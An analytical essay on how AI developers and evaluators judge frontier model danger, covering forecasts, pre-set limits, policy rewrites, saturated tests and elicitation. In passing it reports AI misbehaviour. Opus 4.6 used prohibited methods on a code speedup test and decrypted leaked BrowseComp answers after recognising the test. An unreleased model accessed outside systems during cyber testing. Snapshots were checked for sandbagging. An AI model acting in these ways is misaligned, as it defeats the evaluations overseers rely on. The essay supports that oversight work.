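METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were an estimated 4% faster. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because the people who expected most from AI increasingly refused to work without it, so the experiment lost the comparison it needed. The same problem applies to release decisions. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back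 some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks that the true speedup was probably larger and that developers were faster by early 2026 than a year earlier.

An independent analysis of these data suggests that developers can at least partly tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. Developers may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at judging the size of the benefit.

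People's own estimates have since grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. These answers were not checked by experiment, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR found public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

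METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about it made their estimates more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Evaluators and their advisers also have to estimate what models will soon be able to do. Whether to trust these estimates is a question of calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. One question was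 when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments.

Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

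The mistake affected the experts' estimates of danger. Their median estimate for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%. When they assumed that an AI had matched the top virology team, the median rose to 1.5%. The 0.3% figure therefore rested partly on a wrong belief about what AI could do.

A later study found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of an uplift trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They all had internet access, and a random half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of those without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the three core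 tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI, and 4 of 77 with it. So few succeeded that AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. AI may have helped with one task, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without.

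Virologists made the worst predictions, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Virologists may have done worse because they no longer remember how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Larrick and Feiler note that as people gain expertise, they move further from a novice's point of view, which can make them worse teachers. The same distance might also make them worse at predicting how well novices will do.

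AI helped novices a great deal with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. A forecaster who predicted these results correctly could still be wrong about what the same people would manage in a laboratory.

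People don't always underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects, so evaluators can't rely on correcting for that pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters, whose median predictions were almost exactly right on tests of mathematics and machine-learning research. They expected AI to solve 62% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but it solved 82%. They also underestimated a practical effect, predicting combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies when the figure reached $30.4 billion.

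These forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. That may be right, but OpenAI sets the rating itself and has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. The forecasters were therefore partly predicting how cautious the company would be.

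Cotra came third among the 421, but her forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from about five hours at the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says that a model released in February had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and she raises her forecast to over 100 hours. By August she thought that AI was reaching milestones in several fields 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding.

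Cotra got feedback within months and could revise her forecasts, but nobody can yet check estimates of AI catastrophe against outcomes. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly before 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow.

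A good record on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose long-term judgments to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. The most and least accurate participants did not differ consistently in their views on long-term risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that people may be well calibrated on precise short-term questions but poorly calibrated on vague, distant ones.

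### When an evaluator feels uneasy

An evaluator who has used a model for weeks may feel that something is wrong with it even though its test scores look fine. The best reason to listen is that long hands-on use can reveal things that benchmarks miss. The neonatal nurses noticed infections before the blood tests did. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to recognize that a case fits no familiar pattern, and they think people are much better at this than at judging whether their own confidence is justified.

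Benchmarks can also be too imprecise to settle the matter. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of 12 hours for the February model, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because the model could already do most of the hardest tasks in the test. Someone who has worked with the model might be able to narrow that range.

Medical research gives some support for letting experts examine the raw evidence themselves. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. The lists helped trainees, who might otherwise have overlooked something, but made experienced doctors less accurate. If evaluators are similar, the experienced ones should read some transcripts before seeing a summary, while an executive with little testing experience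 may do better with the summary first.

The METR trial is a reason not to trust hands-on experience too far. Its developers typically had tens to hundreds of hours of practice with AI models and were still wrong about whether AI was saving them time. They also showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with the main coding tool. But they were judging an average effect against an alternative they never saw. An evaluator who finds a particular answer strange is doing something closer to what the nurses did, and can find out whether something is there by immediately reading more transcripts or designing a new test.

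Evaluators have had much less time to learn than the nurses or fire commanders. Kahneman and Klein write that the commanders drew on more than a decade of experience, while respondents to METR's 2026 survey had used AI coding agents for seven months on average. The models also keep changing. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the model before it, so some of what an evaluator learned from the old model may not apply to the new one.

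An evaluator who feels uneasy about a model has good reason to delay a conclusion and investigate, but unease is a poor basis for estimating how dangerous the model is. A lack of unease deserves even less weight, since an evaluator may feel comfortable either because nothing is wrong or because the model's dangerous behaviour is unlike anything they have learned to recognise.

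## Setting decision rules before the results arrive

Evaluators who can't trust their sense of a model's danger can still decide what each result will mean before they test it. For example, a company might commit to stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a certain test.

Such a rule is meant partly to keep judgments consistent. Without one, two evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same results, and one evaluator can treat two similar models differently a few months apart. A rule also makes it harder to reinterpret a result, because the people who set the limit beforehand don't know which answer will be convenient. Once a team knows that its model has scored 81%, it can easily find reasons why the limit was too strict, and some of them may be good.

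### Formulas and clinicians

The evidence that rules can improve decisions goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms an overall judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines a few facts about the case in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information the experts had. Meehl thought the experts went wrong partly because they ignored base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurs among similar people.

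In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much inconsistency alone reduces the accuracy of experts' judgments. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether 861 patients, who already had independent diagnoses, were psychotic or neurotic. Each test gave scores on 11 scales. Goldberg used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, which produced a formula imitating each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

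These formulas contained no knowledge beyond the clinicians' own. Their advantage was that they always gave the same answer for the same scores, while a person may judge the same case differently the second time. Kahneman and Klein consider this consistency the only plausible explanation of the result.

The largest comparison is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The 8 exceptions did not come from any one field. Grove and Meehl had earlier attributed them to a mixture of chance and the extra information the experts had in those studies.

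The experts therefore did at least as well as the formulas in just over half the studies. Kahneman and Klein also warn against treating the results as proof that experts are incompetent. Most of the studies covered settings with weak or noisy cues, where the formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the experts.

### No catastrophes to learn from

A formula can suit judgments that involve weak cues, as release judgments do, but somebody has to fit it to past outcomes. A bank can do this for loans because it has records of many earlier borrowers and knows which repaid. Its statisticians can work out which facts predicted a default and how much weight to give each.

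Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for building a useful formula, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, confidence in the list of variables, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Catastrophic AI risk meets none of these conditions. No frontier model has caused the kind of disaster that capability thresholds describe, so there are no outcomes to fit a formula to. There have also been few frontier models, each differs from the last, and newer models soon saturate the tests.

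A company could use Goldberg's method without data on outcomes, by recording its evaluators' conclusions and building a formula that applies their reasoning more consistently than they do. But Goldberg had hundreds of cases with the same 11 scores, while a team of evaluators sees a handful of models a year, with tests that keep changing. The formula would also copy any mistake the evaluators shared, and nobody could check its predictions of AI catastrophe the way Goldberg could check his formulas against independent diagnoses.

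People choose capability thresholds by judgment, unlike the rules Meehl studied, so the research on formulas gives no reason to think the thresholds are in the right place. It does suggest that a fixed threshold would treat similar models more consistently than a fresh judgment each time.

### Checklists on paper and in practice

A surgical checklist lists what a team should do and when, so it is more like a company's release procedure than Meehl's formulas, which make predictions. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization at eight hospitals around the world. Staff stopped before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they had given antibiotics. The death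 rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

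The two studies differ in how hospitals came to use the checklist. The hospitals in the 2009 study had chosen to take part, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained the staff. In Ontario, the government ordered hospitals to use it, and there was no standard training. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but these reports can't show whether surgeons and nurses really stopped and talked. The surgeon Lucian Leape suggested at the time that many had not.

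The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared hospitals only with their own past, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in deaths. That fall was clearest in poorer countries, while Ontario started with a low death rate and had less room to improve. The Ontario figures are still compatible with a fall in deaths of up to a fifth, so they don't show that checklists are useless.

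AI companies could have the same problem with their own procedures. Anthropic requires internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in its Risk Reports, but a record that the review took place does not show how hard the reviewers looked.

### A limit that moved

Anthropic changed the limit that had been set in advance for Claude Opus 4.6's virology trial. In the trial, PhD biologists used the model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. More failures are therefore reassuring, and an average above the limit supports a rule-out.

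In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered a limit of 25%, or 4.5 critical failures out of 18, and said that an average below this would be an "important signal of increasing model capabilities". For Opus 4.6 it lowered the limit to 10%, or 1.8 failures, after further analysis and advice from experts. It believed the new figure better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory.

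The table compares four models against both limits. The last, Claude Mythos Preview, is a stronger model that Anthropic tested in spring 2026 and did not make generally available.

| Model | Average critical failures | Days allowed | Above the old limit (4.5)? | Above the new limit (1.8)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
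| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 | No | Yes |

The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, which was above both limits, but it made the result look more comfortable by widening the margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8.

Opus 4.6 appears slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but this may be because its group had one less day. Among the three Opus models, the groups with more days had fewer failures. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic adds that participants had 16 working hours regardless of the trial's length, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The groups were also small, with ten people each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Still, an extra day would need to have removed more than two failures from the average protocol to bring Opus 4.6 down to even the old limit.

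The new limit mattered more for the next model. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, which under the old limit would have been the signal Anthropic had said it was looking for, but under the new limit did not count as notable. Anthropic's account of this trial does not mention the old limit, so a reader who had not seen the earlier system card would not know that the result fell between the two. With only 12 participants and a gap of 0.2, the average could easily have landed on the other side.

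Anthropic would probably have handled Mythos Preview the same way if it had kept the old limit. By then it was using the trial to assess help with known weapons, and it had already decided to apply strong filters against such help.

Anthropic's reason for lowering the limit is fair. If a single critical failure ruins the procedure, a protocol with four is useless as written, and 4.5 was a cautious limit. But a rule-out test is meant to be cautious, because people outside the trial would not have to stop after 16 hours and could look for their mistakes and fix them. Under the new limit, the average could fall from five failures to two without triggering a warning.

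In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not say whether it moved the limit before or after it saw the Opus 4.6 results. The change was an ordinary improvement to the test if it came before, but if it came after, it was what setting limits in advance is supposed to prevent, even though the verdict stayed the same.

In another trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept to a rule it had registered in advance. It gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to plan new biological workflows, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. For the result to count, the group with the model had to do significantly better, and at least some of its members had to succeed completely. That group scored about twice as high, but experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to work. Without a rule, an evaluator could have presented the doubled score as alarming or the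 flawed plans as reassuring.

A rule can have more than one cut-off. For a set of automated virology tasks, Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule out its lower weapons threshold, a score above 80% would be a sign that the model had reached it, and anything in between would call for more testing. Rules can also apply to expert opinions. When experts tried to get Mythos Preview to help with weapons, Anthropic asked them to rate its help from 0 to 4. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the model might have reached the higher weapons threshold. None of them did. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 had no such cut-off.

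### Anthropic moves towards overall assessments

The limit in the virology trial was part of a policy that Anthropic had been loosening. The first version, from 2023, set exact requirements for testing. It required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model, but Anthropic later admitted that its methods could not measure such a margin with confidence. The policy also required tests every three months, which Anthropic found led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

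In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and decided instead to argue, for each model, that the model was far enough from the thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains in its change log that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Version 2.2 of the policy still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. But the company could change what it required. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its filters than by stealing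 it, so insiders added little to the risk. That may well be true, but the change came too close to the release for a rule that is supposed to be set before the decision.

Version 3.0 replaced most of this in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved "overly rigid". Its other main argument for the change was that if one careful company paused while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

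Anthropic kept the thresholds in the rewrite and must still say whether a model has crossed them. The answer now has less influence on what happens next, because the main conclusion is an estimate of how much risk remains after safeguards. The estimate is more informative than a yes or no, because a model just below a threshold can be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. It is also harder for an outsider to check, since no particular result would show that the company had made the wrong decision.

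Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. Under the February wording, a model crossed the higher weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons capable of catastrophes far worse than past ones. When the company assessed Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading this model and many others already met that description, because they make people generally more productive. It said it had not meant this, judged the model to be below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

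The new wording came into force on 26 May. To cross the threshold, a model now has to be able to replace the rare specialists such a team would need. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below this threshold, though it described this in the system card as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under February's wording, that would have come close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The newer wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic wrote it after finding that its models arguably met the old one.

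The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to define. It is meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up its own development. In February, Anthropic defined this as a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. In July it also excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

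Anthropic then decided, without relying on a test result, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because the earlier one was about a model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress. This flexible wording let the company declare the threshold met earlier than a test of its current models would have.

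### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI's rules have changed in a similar direction. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release the model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 revision kept only the high and critical levels. OpenAI could now release a high-capability model if it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

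By August 2026, OpenAI was writing another version of its framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The original framework had concentrated on releases rather than internal testing, and OpenAI considered it obsolete for models that could hack by themselves. The company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards.

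One measure it announced was a much firmer rule that staff must stop any process that triggers a security alert from monitoring software unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff still make the difficult judgment about whether the alert is false, but the rule settles in advance what happens if they are unsure. Release policies seldom set such a default. Without one, when an evaluator can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a company can treat the doubt as a reason for caution one month and for going ahead the next.

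### What the published rules commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

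Many frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

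A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The researchers take this as evidence that companies could do much better now, which seems right for governance. The best governance practices added up to 75%, against a median of 20%, and a company can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit without a scientific breakthrough. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices reached only 28%, so companies have few good methods to copy from one another.

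Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment and that they assessed companies' promises, which may differ from what the companies do. A company could score badly and still make careful decisions. The criteria also give higher scores for detail fixed in advance, so Anthropic's rewrite two months later could lower its score even if its assessments improved.

### Binding rules or discretion

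People who want binding rules worry most about who is judging. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that a company like Google decides where its thresholds are, whether a model has crossed them and what to do about it. They see no good reason to treat AI differently from food and medicines, whose makers can't be the only judges of their own products. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. A company would have to be ready to withhold a model that came close to a threshold.

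Google already had a kind of margin. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, which Google had set below the actual threshold, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards as a result. A warning level gives a company time to prepare while the decision is still easy.

Binding rules also let other people make plans, because they can't rely much on commitments that a company can rewrite whenever they become inconvenient. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

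The case for discretion is that a rule can be wrong, and following a wrong rule does harm or wastes effort. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a set level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The company later decided that this level did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. Meeting a deadline would also have made one round of Anthropic's tests worse. The company finished the round three days late in 2024, and says it used the extra time to get better performance out of the model.

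Rules can also make people less watchful. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that human operators become more passive when an algorithm is in charge. When a model has stayed below every limit, evaluators may see no reason to read more transcripts, even if something seemed odd in the ones they read.

Discretion can also lead to more caution. In April 2026, Anthropic made clear in its policy that it could pause development or releases even when no commitment required it to. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. The company also decides when the pause ends.

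The people using the discretion work for companies that gain from releasing models, which weakens this case. Most of the threshold changes described here made a threshold harder to cross. The companies may have started with rules that were too strict and corrected them as they learned, or they may have raised the thresholds to keep their models from crossing them. We can't tell which from the published explanations.

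Outsiders could judge a change to a limit more easily if companies followed fixed rules for making such changes. A company could date every change, state whether it had already seen the results, and report the next few models against both the old limit and the new one. Someone with no stake in the release could approve the change. Anthropic does some of this for its policy. It keeps a public change log, and only the board can amend the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But in 2024 the board stopped approving individual tests in advance, so a change like the one from 4.5 failures to 1.8 probably doesn't need its consent.

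## Reading test results that do not settle the question

A limit set in advance doesn't help much when the result could mean several things. Anthropic set limits for most of the automated tests it gave Claude Opus 4.6 and published the scores, but it still could not say with confidence whether the model was below the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's whole job.

The table shows the main results. As with any rule-out test, a model past the line may still be below the threshold. The line for hard software tasks marks an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of tasks that take a software engineer two to eight hours.

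| Test | Opus 4.6 | Line | Past the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | 22.5 | No |
| Making code run faster | 190× with the standard scaffold, 427× with an experimental one | 100× | Yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× | Yes |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.975 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Teaching a four-legged robot to move | 21.99 | 12 | Yes |
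| Forecasting from past data, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | No |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 65.8% | 90% | No |
| Small research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Computational biology | Past the lower line on 6 of 6 tasks | Varies by task | Yes |

Anthropic estimates how long an expert would need to reach some of these scores. Most of the estimates for the thresholds Opus 4.6 passed are a day's work or less. Two scores would take an expert about 40 hours: a 300-fold speedup of the code, which Opus 4.6 reached only with the experimental scaffold, and the threshold for the compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which it missed. The tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about work that takes a day, but little about the weeks-long work that makes up a large part of a researcher's job.

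Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone", where it could not cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold or tell how far the model was from it. Most of the research tests could no longer rule this out, and the 427-fold speedup suggested that better tools might bring out more ability. But the company found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, though an entry-level researcher would have found them straightforward. Its staff survey also supported ruling the threshold out.

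Seven months later, Anthropic sounded more confident about a more capable model, judging Mythos 5.1 to be "well below" its human researchers and engineers. The two verdicts are not directly comparable, because the company had rewritten the threshold in between. It had also changed the evidence it considered, and now looked at where the model fell short of human researchers and how fast AI research was moving inside the company.

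### When every model passes

A test can show that a model is below a capability threshold only while models still fail it. Once models pass easily, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it. Opus 4.6 solved almost every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic said its cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress, and it planned to stop using its main set of AI research tests.

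The previous model's score is often enough to show that a test can no longer rule anything out. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the small research projects, just above the threshold of 0.6, before Opus 4.6 took the test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the two models scored 47.7% and 48.3%, both more than double the experts' average. Neither score is near 100%, but both are so far above the threshold that another pass adds almost no information.

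A model can saturate a safety test, scoring near the top of its range, without being dangerous. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to score in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. This is reasonable, since failing to sway simulated people would suggest that a model is probably harmless, but a model that succeeds may still fail with real people. Without a harder test, though, the company has no good way to notice when a model does cross the threshold.

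### Set-ups that hide an ability

A low score may result from the test set-up. Capability elicitation means using prompts, tools and scaffolds to get a model's best performance in a test. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is.

The code speedup test shows how much the scaffold, the software around the model, can change a result. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with the experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40, so changing the scaffold moved the model's best result from just under a day's work to more than a week's.

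The gap between a model's scores in two set-ups gives a rough idea of how much a test might be missing, so a score from a single set-up deserves more suspicion. Prompts also affect scores. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible and write its own tests first, its score on the full set of 500 software problems rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. On the 45 hard problems, the model scored about 3 percentage points below the threshold. Another 0.6 points would not have closed that gap, though a better scaffold might have.

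A higher effort setting can also lower a model's score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% on "high" effort and 59.5% on "max". Evaluators who test only on "max" may underestimate the model's ability.

### From a score to real harm

Evaluators can measure an ability accurately and still not know what it would let someone do. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic expects that a model scoring badly on these questions could not help design new weapons, but the company doesn't know what score should cause alarm. It is also unsure how much laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge.

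Comparing a model's score only with the previous model's can hide a gradual rise in capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49% on these questions, Opus 4.5 52% and Opus 4.6 60%, and neither increase looks like the point at which a model became dangerous. If evaluators approve each model because it is only slightly better than one they already approved, they could approve a dangerous model without ever seeing a large jump. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" and for that reason did not treat the test as strong evidence for a rule-out. Evaluators can guard against it by comparing a new model's score with that of a model from several generations back, or with a fixed threshold.

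The same worry came up in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 in the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An evaluator who focuses on the time saved will be more worried than one who focuses on feasibility.

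Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher weapons threshold, but wants to know what test score would have put it above. If the developer can't name one, it isn't really using the test to decide whether the model crosses the threshold.

He disagrees with Anthropic about AI research. Days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, so the main estimate is just below the threshold and the upper one is well above it. The estimate and the threshold may also measure different things, since speeding up research doesn't always speed up progress in model capabilities by the same amount.

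### Which version took the test

A model's abilities don't all improve together during training. Some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or AI research, so Anthropic counted the best score from any snapshot.

Tests with human participants take too long to repeat for every snapshot. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming and uplift trials, including the virology trial, on an earlier helpful-only version. It inferred from automated tests that this version was about as capable as the released model. But it described its automated tests for the higher weapons threshold as largely saturated. Two versions can get similar scores on a saturated test while differing in ability. This is a weak point in the argument for the biology verdict, which rested mainly on the human trials.

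Comparing snapshots can also help evaluators look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model started sandbagging partway through training, its scores might fall. Anthropic compared snapshots on about 200 tasks and found a clear drop on eight. On three of these, later versions refused to answer, but the helpful-only version answered and scored well. Two others were AI research tests that were nearly saturated and easy to cheat on, and a sixth drop came from a quirk that disappeared when the model had more room to work. Anthropic could not fully explain the drops on the last two, both weapons tasks, and attributed them to harmless variation after "a cursory investigation".

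A system card that doesn't say which version took each test leaves readers unable to make these checks.

### Graders that are wrong

A grader can reject a good answer because of its format, or accept one that breaks the rules. Anthropic had Claude compare results across its AI research tests and found both problems. In two parts of a code speedup test, Opus 4.6 used methods that the instructions prohibited. It also sometimes kept changing a working solution until it introduced a bug.

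Anthropic ran each of these tests 30 times and usually reported the best score, so a few attempts spoiled by bugs make little difference. Cheating matters more because one unnoticed case could set the best score. That would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic does not mention forbidden methods when describing the 427-fold result, so readers can't tell whether they contributed.

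Leaked answers also inflate scores. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but people have posted its answers in papers, blogs and code repositories that a model may come across while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained in either way is not evidence of how well the model searches.

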